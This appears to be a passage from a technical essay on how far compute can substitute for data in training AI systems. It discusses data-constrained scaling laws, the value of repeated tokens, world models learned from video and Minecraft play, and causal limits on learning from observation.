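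The result is sound, but the ceiling depends on what counts as the intended output, Y. Many different programs can satisfy the same specification, so the ceiling is low if Y is one exact text but can be 100% if Y is any program that passes the tests. Majumdar acknowledges this and defines the ceiling for code by what the program does. The same question is harder for creative writing, because a reader who wants a good poem does not want one particular poem. A model could write an excellent poem without matching any target, so a limit on how well it can guess what somebody had in mind is not a limit on how good its work can be.

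To illustrate the theory, Majumdar compares the best scores on a number of public tests and checks whether the leading models now score about the same. On the mathematics tests where they do, the top scores are close to perfect. On most writing tests, the leading models have similar scores well below the maximum. Question-answering tests fall in between, and scores on two with more ambiguous questions, Natural Questions and QuAC, have also levelled off far below full marks. This pattern fits the theory, but it would also appear if the reference answers contained errors or if graders disagreed. Similar scores among today's best models also do not show that a much better model would score the same.

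### Perfect prediction of text is not omniscience

A language model that reached the floor would still be predicting the text that people write, whether or not it is true. Some advocates of scaling overlooked this when they argued that such a model would come close to knowing everything. They reasoned that text describes nearly every part of the world, so predicting it perfectly would require a model of all of it.

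Given the prompt "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", a perfect predictor of today's text would give the highest probabilities to continuations saying that doctors have not found one or that some useless supplement works. Even if the cure could be worked out from the training data, stating it would be a prediction error, because hardly anyone writes that. Adding a heading that dates the page to 2050 does not help much, since the existing pages with such headings are fiction and speculation. Further training on questions and answers makes the predictor imitate a helpful person who answers questions, but this person knows only as much as the example answers show.

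Early in training, a model usually gains knowledge as its predictions improve. Learning that Paris is in France, for example, helps it predict a lot of text more accurately. Once the model has learned what most writers know, more of the remaining improvement comes from modelling their misconceptions, habits and typing errors, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean that the model gives truer answers.

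However, a predictor can learn things that the writers of its training text did not know. The list of primes is one example, since predicting it would require a skill that its author did not need. Scientific papers are a more realistic example. A chemist can measure the melting point of a new compound and write it down, but a model has to predict the number from the preceding description, and training rewards any real regularity that helps. Perfect prediction would therefore require a good deal of science that nobody has stated. Extracting that science is a separate problem, because the model will express it only where the answer is a likely continuation.

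Text also does not always reveal what caused it. Different theories of why people act as they do may predict nearly the same sentences, and a perfect Bayesian reader would then remain undecided among them. Scientists deal with such cases by running experiments in which they change one thing, hold the others fixed and see which theory fails. A model trained on a fixed collection of text can use experimental results that people have already reported, but someone has to run a new experiment to find out its result.

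In the paper *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen draws a similar conclusion about AI systems that improve themselves. He accepts that an AI could rewrite its software to run more efficiently, but argues that no amount of rewriting can give it a much broader or deeper understanding of the outside world than the data in its memory already provide. He compares such a system with people, who can correct mistakes and gain insight by reflection but must eventually test their ideas on something other than themselves.

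This is right about the entropy but hasty about the gap, as one of Heylighen's own examples shows. He suggests that neural networks might find molecular causes of cancer in data that researchers have already collected. This discovery would need no new measurements until somebody wanted to confirm it. He also attributes the limits of prediction in societies, markets and weather to an "intrinsic" uncertainty that includes complicated interactions as well as chance and missing information. Predicting the interactions is partly a matter of calculation, which more compute can improve, but in chaotic systems small errors in the starting measurements grow and limit how far ahead anyone can forecast.

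His evidence that these limits already constrain AI systems is thin. He cites early results in which AI agents did worse than human researchers on open-ended questions, even with plenty of compute. Those agents may have lacked information that only new observations could provide, or they may have used what they had poorly, as a model does when it fails to factor a number. A low score fits both explanations, but researchers could distinguish them by giving the same agents more data in one trial and a stronger model in another.

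## How far unlimited compute can stretch a fixed amount of data

We can test whether compute can replace data by holding the data fixed and increasing compute. The loss will fall for a while and then level off. If it levels off at the irreducible loss E, more compute has lowered it as far as more data could have. Any remaining gap above E is loss that more compute cannot remove, at least with that training method.

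The question is practical because compute is growing much faster than text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the compute used to train language models grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3%. At those rates, compute would grow about a thousandfold in five years and text by only 16%. Developers would then have to use the extra compute in ways that don't require new text, such as training larger models or making more passes over the text they already have.

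### Two hundred million tokens and no limit on compute

Kim and colleagues gave their models 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as two thousand books, and put no limit on compute. They chose a small corpus so that they could spend far more compute per token than is usual. They measured the loss on other text from the same source.

The first experiments used extra compute in the usual way, with larger models and more passes over the text, called epochs. A model with 300 million parameters improved over the first several epochs and then got worse because of overfitting, in which a model memorizes incidental details of its training text, such as the exact wording of one page, and relies on them when it predicts new text. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss only slightly, by less than 0.1 nats per token, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with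 600 million. The best loss with this approach was 3.75.

The main remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the data keep pushing it up, and real regularities do this more than accidents. The usual setting is 0.1. When the researchers tuned weight decay together with the number of epochs and the size of the training steps, the best setting for their largest models was 3.2, more than thirty times the usual value. The loss now fell with every increase in model size, and the results for four sizes fitted

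L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. At 1.4 billion parameters the formula gives about 3.47, so an infinitely large model would gain only another 0.04 nats. Three constants fitted to four points leave little room to check the formula. But the estimated limit moved by no more than 0.02 across three repetitions with different random seeds, and the largest model was already close to it.

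### Several small models instead of one large one

Compute can also go into an ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different data order, and averaged their outputs. As the number of 300-million-parameter models grew, the loss approached 3.34. Three of them, with 900 million parameters in total, had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of infinite size, so the arrangement of parameters matters as well as their number.

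Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) propose a theory of why averaging separately trained models helps. Data often contain several clues to the same answer, any one of which is usually enough. A single model tends to learn one clue and miss the rest, but separately trained models learn different ones, so their average uses more of the information in the data.

The ensemble did better when its members were trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than was best for a single model. Each member overfitted more, but the limit for the ensemble fell from 3.34 to 3.27. Letting both the number of models and their size grow lowered it to 3.17. That last figure is extrapolated twice, first by fitting a curve for each model size as the number of models grows, then by fitting another curve through the limits of those curves.

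The original recipe would need an estimated 5.17 times as much data, or about a billion tokens, to reach a loss of 3.17. Weight decay and larger models account for a factor of 2.29, and ensembling accounts for the rest. These figures rely on extrapolation to infinite size. Of the models actually trained, the best single model did as well as the original recipe would with 2.09 times as much data, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models did as well as it would with 3.75 times as much. This is a large reduction in the data needed, since web text growing at 3% a year would take more than fifty years to increase fivefold.

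A single small model can retain most of the gain from ensembling. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write text and then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on this text mixed with the original data. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained on the original data alone. Even when a single 300-million-parameter model wrote the text instead of the ensemble, the new model reached a loss of about 3.43. This improvement does not violate the data processing inequality, because the first model had not extracted all the information in the 200 million tokens of original data, and the new model was trained on those tokens too.

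The gains also carried over to tests of ability, although one comparison overstates them. On three mathematics tests, an ensemble of eight models, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6%, against 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. But the ensemble used improved training settings, while the model trained on more data used the original ones. On the smaller dataset, the improved settings alone raised a single model's average from 30.6% to 35.8%.

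### A limit of the method or of the data

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens to see how the best loss depends on the amount of data. The fitted curves for all three recipes (the original one, strong weight decay, and ensembles of growing models) level off between 1.89 and 1.96 nats, the researchers' estimate of E for this text. With 200 million tokens, the loss is about 1.8 nats above E for the original recipe and more than 1.2 nats above E for the best one, so better use of unlimited compute closed slightly less than a third of the gap. By the test above, compute considerably reduced the need for data but did not come near to eliminating it.

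The curves also have almost the same slope. With any of the recipes, halving the remaining distance to E would take about 18 to 20 times as much data. The best recipe therefore needs about a fifth as much data as the original one at every corpus size. If the fits are right, someone who already uses the best recipe cannot get that reduction again by using more compute.

However, the limits of 3.75, 3.43, 3.34, 3.27 and 3.17 all came from the same 200 million tokens, and only the method changed. The lowest is therefore an upper bound on the limit set by the data, and a better method could lower it further. Nobody knows what the ideal learner described earlier would achieve with the same text.

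Even that learner could not recover facts that the text neither states nor implies, and two thousand books' worth of web pages omit most of the people, towns and products mentioned on other pages. The remaining 1.2 nats probably come partly from these missing facts and partly from patterns that better training could extract, but the proportions are unknown.

### Does a different architecture need less data?

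Most language models read text from left to right and predict the next token. To train a masked diffusion model, the training program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the rest. The program hides different tokens on each pass through the data, so the same passage gives the model a somewhat different task each time. In 2025 two research groups, led by Jinjie Ni and Mihir Prabhudesai, reported that diffusion models beat left-to-right models when both trained repeatedly on limited data. This suggested that changing a model's design could reduce the amount of data it needs where making it larger could not.

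*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this advantage came from the training settings, using 100 million tokens and models with 257 million parameters. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the left-to-right model 3.88, consistent with the earlier studies. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the left-to-right model 3.42. The losses were also comparable at 140 and 664 million parameters.

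The comparison is inexact because the figure for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss, and the researchers tuned weight decay only for the left-to-right models. Diffusion might therefore keep a small advantage, but most of the original gap came from overfitting in the left-to-right models. Both kinds of model typically use transformers and differ mainly in the prediction task, so the original result was only weak evidence about architecture.

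Hiding random tokens during training still helps a little once weight decay is well tuned. Xu and colleagues trained left-to-right models on two versions of each passage, one intact and one with random tokens hidden. The gain was about 0.006 nats for a model with 72 million parameters and 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. They estimate that hiding tokens is worth about 1.3 times as much data for corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens. The score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing gives 50%, so the rise means less than it seems to.

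Their experiments also exposed a fault in the Chinchilla formula, which treats a shortage of parameters and a shortage of data as separate costs. By that formula, having 100 million tokens instead of 400 million should raise the loss by the same amount for every model. In fact the cost grew with model size, because the smallest models could not make full use of the extra data anyway. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a formula that joins the two shortages:

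L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

Here U is the number of unique tokens in the corpus, and ρ controls how sharply the bottleneck shifts from parameters to data. When fitted to corpora of 100 to 300 million tokens, this formula predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's formula.

Its estimate of E is much less convincing. For an infinitely large model, the fit becomes L = 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, with U in billions, so E would be 0.306 nats per token. At roughly four bytes per token, that is less than 0.08 nats per byte, whereas the floors consistent with the best current models on recent web pages were between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte. The formula predicts nearby losses well, but a fourfold range of corpus sizes is far too narrow to estimate the loss as U goes to infinity. It is therefore uncertain how far the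 limit for a fixed corpus is from E, though both studies put that limit well above E.

### What a repeated token is worth

Ensembles and stronger weight decay improve what a model gets from a corpus without saying what each extra pass contributes. In July 2026 Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, proposed a formula for this. They count fresh tokens D separately from derived tokens D′, which come from repeating or rewriting the fresh ones:

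L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β.

The coefficient η is the average value of a derived token. At η = 1 it is as good as a fresh one, and at η = 0 it is worthless. Let r be D′/D, which for repetition is the number of extra epochs. Then

η = (R*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R*)).

The extra epochs together are worth ηr copies of the corpus, or R*(1 − e^(−r/R*)). When r is small, this is almost r, so the first repetitions count nearly in full. As r grows, it approaches R*, so the corpus is worth at most D(1 + R*) fresh tokens, however much compute is available to repeat it.

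In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had proposed a similar formula with a constant R*. Qin and colleagues let it depend on the model and the data:

R* = K(D/N)^ρ N^σ.

They fitted this to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens. For repetition, they found ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41.

A model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens has 20 tokens per parameter, about what the Chinchilla paper recommends. For this model, ln R* is 10.93 − 0.42 × ln 20 − 0.41 × ln(600,000,000) = 10.93 − 1.26 − 8.29 = 1.38, so R* is about 4. Repeating the corpus endlessly is therefore equivalent to training on about five times as much fresh data, or 60 billion tokens. With the fitted B = 16,597 and β = 0.435, the data term of the loss changes as follows.

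| Epochs over 12 billion tokens | Worth in fresh tokens | Data term, nats | Data term if every token were fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 billion | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 23 billion | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 37 billion | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 55 billion | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| No limit | 60 billion | 0.34 | 0 |

About three quarters of the possible gain comes within four epochs. The predicted total loss falls from 2.71 to 2.36, which is still 1.01 nats above the fitted E of 1.35. The limited data accounts for 0.34 nats of that gap, and the small size of the model accounts for 0.67.

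These numbers are quite uncertain. The 95% interval for ln K runs from 9.7 to 13.5, and the one for ρ from −0.71 to −0.15. Errors in the constants offset one another, so combining the extremes would overstate the uncertainty. A better check is to vary how many outliers are dropped. Qin and colleagues dropped the 15 runs that fitted worst, but also published constants for dropping 0 to 30. With ρ held at −0.42, those constants put R* between about 2.4 and 7. But the fits with a higher ceiling mostly have a smaller β, so endless repetition removes roughly half of the data term in every case. The typical error for runs that repeated data was about 3.5% of the loss, or 0.08 nats in this example, which is more than the difference between ten epochs and an unlimited number.

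For a model with 7 billion parameters and the same 20 tokens per parameter, R* falls to about 1.5. Repeating the corpus endlessly would then be equivalent to training once on a corpus 2.5 times as large, and would lower the data term only from 0.24 to 0.16. These figures are extrapolations, because the model is nearly twelve times larger than any in the fit and its 140 billion tokens are almost five times the largest corpus in the fit.

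R* drops because the corpus grows with the model when the ratio is kept at 20 tokens per parameter. If the corpus stays at 12 billion tokens, the exponents almost cancel, and R* is still about 4 for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the formula does not quite imply that large models benefit less from repetition. Given the wide interval for ρ, the near-cancellation could be a coincidence of the fit.

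Qin and colleagues also used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to paraphrase each document up to 16 times, for instance as a table or as questions and answers. For the smallest models, training on these paraphrases worked much better than repeating the original documents. At 14 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted R* is roughly 95 for paraphrases and 19 for repetition. But at 600 million parameters, it is about 0.7 for paraphrases and 4 for repetition. If this trend is extrapolated, paraphrasing becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above.

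Part of the early advantage may come from outside the corpus. The paraphrasing model was larger than every model trained on its paraphrases, and it had learned from its own large body of text. If some of that knowledge passed into the paraphrases, the small models indirectly used more data than the experiment counted, and the need for data had moved to the paraphrasing model. The result also covers only one paraphrasing model and a handful of formats. A separate scaling law for rewritten text appeared in October 2026.

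### Does repetition stop helping, or start to hurt?

A derived token in this formula can be worthless but never harmful. The overfitting in the first experiments with 200 million tokens shows that real repetition can do harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count every repeated token as if it were fresh and add a penalty. Their simplest formula is

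L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U,

where R is the number of extra epochs. The penalty grows with each epoch, and faster when the model is large relative to the corpus. In a fuller version it grows more than in proportion to the number of epochs. After enough repetition the penalty exceeds the benefit and the loss rises, so the best result comes from stopping in time.

With the usual weight decay, this simple penalty accounted for 95% of the variance in loss among repeated runs, compared with 58% for a saturating formula with a constant R*. Lovelace and colleagues also trained the model that each formula predicted would be best for 500 million tokens and a fixed compute budget. The Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and ten epochs, and that model reached a loss of 3.02. A saturating formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, for a loss of 2.96. The fuller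 penalty formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, for a loss of 2.88. Because of overfitting, the largest model, trained for the fewest epochs, made the best use of the same compute. This counts against a constant ceiling, but Lovelace and colleagues did not test Qin and colleagues' variable ceiling.

Stronger weight decay narrows the disagreement. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty coefficient P by about 70%. The constant-ceiling formula then explained 95% of the variance, compared with 99% for the simple penalty. The fitted E also rose from 1.84 to 2.05 nats, although the text was the same. This is another reason not to equate E with the entropy of the text.

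*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) tries to measure the value of repetition more directly by comparing repeated runs with both a single epoch on the same text and an equally long run on fresh text. In the main experiment, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five epochs when the whole run was at most 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs when it was 300. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single epoch on the same text ended with a higher loss than that epoch, a result that no value of η between 0 and 1 can describe.

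Chai and Xiong found that the loss added by repeating text instead of using fresh text depends almost entirely on z, the number of extra epochs multiplied by N/U (parameters per unique token). The added loss is 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte. Lovelace and colleagues use the same combination of epochs, model size and corpus size in their simplest penalty for repetition. Two groups with different corpora and training methods thus agree that repetition does more harm when there are fewer unique tokens per parameter.

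The table applies the formulas to the same cases to show where they differ. It gives the increase in loss, in nats per token, when a model with 600 million parameters trains on repeated tokens instead of the same number of fresh ones.

| Formula and weight decay | 12 billion tokens, 10 epochs | 600 million tokens, 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Saturating benefit, weight decay tuned | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Rising penalty, weight decay 1.0 | below 0.01 | 0.09 |
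| Rising penalty, weight decay 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Rising penalty, no weight decay | 0.03 | 1.1 |

The saturating formula comes from Qin and colleagues. The rows with weight decay of 1.0 and 0.1 use the fuller penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. The last row uses the formula of Chai and Xiong, converted at an assumed 4.5 bytes per token. Some entries extrapolate beyond the data behind the formulas, since Lovelace and colleagues used at most 6 billion different tokens and the largest model in Chai and Xiong's main experiment had 361 million parameters.

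When data are scarce, the predicted harm from repetition rises steeply as weight decay gets weaker. The saturating formula was fitted to runs with tuned weight decay, and its prediction is close to that of the penalty formula with strong weight decay. Much of the dispute over whether repetition merely stops helping or does harm therefore seems to be about how well each group prevented overfitting. When data are plentiful, all the formulas predict little harm. The saturating formula predicts the most, but only slightly more than its typical error.

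Qin and colleagues found that a repeated token loses value as the number of fresh tokens per parameter rises, but Chai and Xiong found the opposite. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to inferring that value from a fitted formula. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths of a bit can substantially change the inferred amount of data. Weight decay could be another reason. Qin and colleagues tuned it, but Chai and Xiong used none, so overfitting was worst in their models with few tokens per parameter. Repeating Chai and Xiong's direct measurements with tuned weight decay would help to decide between the explanations.

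How far a fixed number of tokens can stretch also depends on their content and on how the training program presents them. Chai and Xiong presented the same tokens the same number of times in different orders. Repeating each portion of the corpus several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. After 16 epochs, the loss of a model trained on program code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss of one trained on books had not risen.

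### What models this small cannot show

None of the models used to fit the formulas had more than 2 billion parameters, and most had far fewer. Kim and colleagues' claim that better training saves the same proportion of data at every scale rests on corpora of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, only an eightfold range. Qin and colleagues' formula implies that repetition helps less as the corpus grows. This does not directly contradict the claim, because Kim and colleagues' baseline already includes the best number of repetitions, and their saving comes from weight decay, larger models and ensembles. But it is a reason to doubt that a fivefold saving on a small corpus would carry over to one with trillions of tokens.

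Qin and colleagues tested how well their formula extrapolates by fitting it only to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicting the losses of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%. For the 7-billion-parameter example, an error of that size would be about 0.15 nats, while the predicted gain from endless repetition is only 0.08 nats. Some of the error would cancel out because it would affect the loss equally with and without repetition, but the predicted gain is still too small to rely on.

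Results from small models may also underestimate how much a fixed corpus limits a large one, since having less data hurt larger models more across the whole range of sizes that Xu and colleagues tested. A much larger model could learn more from additional text, so it loses more when no more is available.

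## Whether self-supervised learning removes the need for an environment

Nobody had to supply correct answers to the models in the previous section, because their training programs took both the questions and the answers from the text. This method, called self-supervised learning, frees a system from most human labelling, but the questions and answers still have to come from data. How far it also frees a system from the world therefore depends on what stored recordings contain.

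### Where the targets come from

In supervised learning, a person attaches an answer to each example, such as the word "cat" to a photograph. A self-supervised program hides part of the data and uses the hidden part as the answer. Given "The kettle began to", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then reveals the actual next token, "boil", and adjusts the model's parameters so that "boil" would have received a slightly higher probability. It does this at every position, so a passage of a thousand tokens provides 999 training examples.

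Video is harder because much of its detail is unpredictable. A model that had to predict every pixel would use much of its capacity on details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that predicts a summary of the hidden parts of a video rather than their pixels. Each training step has four parts.

- The program cuts a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels in size, and hides some of them.
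- A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, which serve as the summary.
- A second network, the predictor, receives these lists and the positions of the hidden blocks, and guesses the lists for the hidden blocks.
- A copy of the encoder reads the whole clip and computes the lists that the predictor should have produced. The program then adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference.

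The encoder could make prediction trivial by producing the same numbers for every clip. To discourage this, the program sets the copy's parameters to a slow-moving average of the encoder's and never adjusts them to make the match easier.

Although the targets come from a copy of the model, the copy computes them from footage that the encoder did not receive, and somebody had to record that footage. People also influence what the model learns. Assran and colleagues selected YouTube scenes that resembled existing research collections, which raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.4 points. For the tests, they had to train a small extra network on labelled examples, because a model trained only on videos has not learned names for what they show. Self-supervision thus removes labels from the largest stage of training but does not reduce the need for recordings.

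### Why recordings might be enough

A system can learn from a recording of past contact with the world without repeating that contact. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, which is more than anyone sees in a lifetime. People in such videos drop, pour, cut and stack most of the things that people handle, so the footage shows the results of many actions. Gravity and friction do not change, so old footage remains a good guide to them. If current models extract only part of what the footage contains, larger ones can learn more from it without any new filming. A machine would then need new contact only to learn how its own motor commands relate to the movements it has watched, and that might take very little.

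Assran and colleagues' results support the point that a larger model can get more out of the same recordings. They trained models of three sizes on the same video and tested how well each could predict what a cook would do one second later. The right action was among the model's five best guesses 32.7% of the time with 300 million parameters and 38.0% with a billion. The best earlier system reached 27.6%. The larger model's accuracy fell, however, when it had to predict further ahead.

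### A robot arm after a million hours of video

After this training, V-JEPA 2 could fill in missing parts of a clip, but it had no input for actions. It could not compare the results of moving an arm left and moving it right, so nobody could use it to choose a movement. Assran and colleagues therefore kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on just under 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection of people operating a robot arm by remote control. That is about one hour of robot data for every 16,000 hours of video. The recordings included the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand in each frame, and the change between consecutive frames served as the action. The recordings had no labels for the task or whether the attempt succeeded.

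To control a robot, the program receives a picture of the goal. It samples 800 possible movements, predicts the summary of the image that each would produce, and keeps the movements whose predicted summaries are closest to the summary of the goal. After ten rounds of sampling near the best candidates, the robot makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and starts again. Each movement takes about 16 seconds to plan.

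Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on over a million robot trajectories and then on all of Droid, while V-JEPA 2's predictor had trained on only 23,000 trajectories.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot data | Octo |
|---|---|---|
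| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence that watching can replace a great deal of experience with a robot. But the individual success rates are rough. The robot placed a box more often than it grasped one, even though placing it requires grasping it first. People also supplied two intermediate pictures for the placing tasks, which made planning easier.

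The predictions went wrong when the robot's base was out of view, because the image did not show which way the robot's "forward" pointed. A larger model could not have recovered that direction from the same image. The researchers tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

Training on more video did not guarantee better control. Cosmos, a video-generation model, had been trained on 20 million hours of video, and Assran and colleagues then trained it further on Droid with actions. In one laboratory, it reached the right position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. But planning each movement took four minutes, even with only 80 candidates per round, so the test does not show whether the failures came from its predictions or its limited search.

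Newer systems need less action data or use it better, but they still need some. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added V-JEPA 2's summaries as an input, trained a real robot on one-fifth of the usual trajectories, and still beat the standard method. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organizes its predictions around separate objects, succeeded in 86.1% of planning tasks with a robot arm, compared with 35.2% for the updated V-JEPA 2.1. Its predictor also trained on Droid trajectories, so the change in architecture helped but did not replace the robot data. In *JEPA-ICL* (2026), a robot is shown a video of a person doing the task and succeeds 80% of the time on tasks from its training. In one comparison on unfamiliar tasks, where the system also had ten robot demonstrations of each task, its success rate was 6.5 points higher with the human video than without it.

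### Learning Minecraft without playing it

In the video game Minecraft, players can get diamonds through a long sequence of gathering materials and making tools. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get one, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set out to teach a program called Dreamer 4 to do this without playing the game during training. They trained it on 2,541 hours of play by paid players, with every action logged.

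Dreamer 4 first learned a world model, which predicts the next video frames from the previous frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards, which the researchers derived from game events in the logs. Finally, it used compute in place of contact with the game, trying actions inside the world model and learning to favour those that led to predicted rewards.

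In a thousand one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% and an iron pickaxe in 29%. It found diamonds in about seven games (0.7%). No earlier program had found any without playing the game during training. A program that started from Google's general vision-language model Gemma 3 made iron pickaxes in 11% of games. OpenAI's VPT, which had trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube video with actions guessed by another model, rarely got beyond making sticks. The methods differ in several ways, but a program that simply imitated the paid players also beat VPT, which suggests that a small amount of accurate action data can be more useful than a large amount of guessed data.

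Dreamer 4's predecessor learned from its own play, without any human recordings. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Its controls were easier and included simplified crafting, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, Dreamer 4's diamonds in seven games out of a thousand are a modest result compared with what other programs have learned by playing.

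In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but revealed the actions for only part of it. Without actions, a model can only learn the range of things that might happen next. On their scale, a model trained with no actions scores 0% and one trained with all of them scores 100%. A model given ten hours of actions scored 53% on one measure of image accuracy and 75% on another. With 100 hours, the scores rose to 85% and 100%. They conclude that the model gets most of its knowledge from video without actions.

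That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. The measures compare predicted and actual images over 16 frames, which is less than a second of play. Hafner and colleagues did not train an agent on the reduced data, so nobody knows how often an agent trained with 100 hours of actions would make an iron pickaxe. The unlabelled video also came from the same paid players as the labelled video, and web video may be less useful.

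In a further test, the model saw video of the whole game but received actions only for its ordinary landscape, the Overworld. In the Nether and the End, two very different regions, it still achieved 76% and 80% of the accuracy gained from having all the actions. When the researchers also left out the Nether video, the model predicted that region poorly. The model could apply what it had learned about the controls to regions it had seen only on video, but it needed the video to predict those regions well.

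Practice inside a world model also cannot reveal where the model is wrong, because the same model produces the feedback. Dreamer 4's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in its imagined inventory sometimes change without cause. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding a small amount of corrective experience from the real game.

### Seeing and doing

Their comparison with an older Minecraft model, Oasis, shows another way predictions from recordings can fail. When a person playing inside Oasis placed a few blocks, the model soon showed large structures that the person had not built. This is probably because people who place a few blocks usually go on building. The prediction fits what players tend to do but is wrong about what a particular keypress causes.

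The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes questions about association from questions about intervention in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). For example, a shop's records can show an association, such as that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Those records alone cannot show what would happen if the shop intervened by doubling its price, because customers would react to the change. Pearl places counterfactuals above both kinds of question. These ask what would have happened if something had been different.

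Suppose two petrol stations, North and South, each charge a high or a low price every day. In one world, North sets its price by tossing a coin and South copies it 90% of the time. In another, the roles are reversed. In both worlds, the prices match on nine days out of ten and each station charges the high price half the time. Predicting one price from the other leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty a day in either world, as in the weather example. The pattern of prices differs between the two worlds only when someone takes over a station and sets its price.

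| | South copies North | North copies South |
|---|---|---|
| Both stations charge the same, on an ordinary day | 90% | 90% |
| South is high when an experimenter sets North high | 90% | 50% |
| North is high when an experimenter sets South high | 50% | 90% |

A million days of ordinary prices would not help identify the right world, because both worlds give every possible record the same probability. Even the ideal learner described earlier would end with the odds it started with. During the experiment, a predictor that wrongly assumed South copies North would lose 1.74 bits a day, compared with a minimum of 1 bit. Ten days of setting North's price would typically favour the true world by about 40 to one if South copies North, and by more than 160 to one if it does not.

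The causal hierarchy theorem generalizes this example. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that in almost all causal models, observations do not fully determine the results of interventions. "Almost all" here means that exceptions exist, but a model picked at random has zero probability of being one.

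Observation can leave out a lot of information about the effects of interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems in which a description of fixed length answers every observational question, but answering the questions about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the number of variables. Even unlimited observation would not supply those bits. These systems are worst cases, and nobody has measured how much of this kind of information is missing from videos of kitchens and workshops.

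The theorem also does not rule out learning about causes from observation when other information is available. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) notes that the causal direction may be recoverable if the randomness enters in a different way. Video often helps by showing the order of events. If North always changes its sign an hour before South, North is unlikely to be copying South's new price. But both stations might be following a wholesaler whose prices the camera does not show. In that case, an experimenter who changed North's price would not affect South's.

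The recordings used to train V-JEPA 2's robot model and Dreamer 4 also include interventions, because people moved the robot arm and pressed the keys. This is why a small amount of data with logged actions is so useful. But people choose their actions for reasons, and a model can learn to predict outcomes from those reasons instead of from the actions. If Dreamer 4's world model were given the player's task, it could learn to predict success because success was the aim. Hafner and colleagues therefore hid the task from the part of the network that predicts the video. They also trained those predictions on ordinary play, because a selection rich in successes would have made them too optimistic.

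### Learning from other people's experiments

Andrew Lampinen and colleagues argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that AI systems can learn to experiment from records of experiments, as a person can by reading about them. A program that imitates recordings of an expert can learn to try each variable in turn, see which ones affect the outcome and use those to reach a goal. It can then apply this strategy to causal links that never appeared in its training data. Explanations in the recordings, such as why the expert made a particular test, help it learn the strategy.

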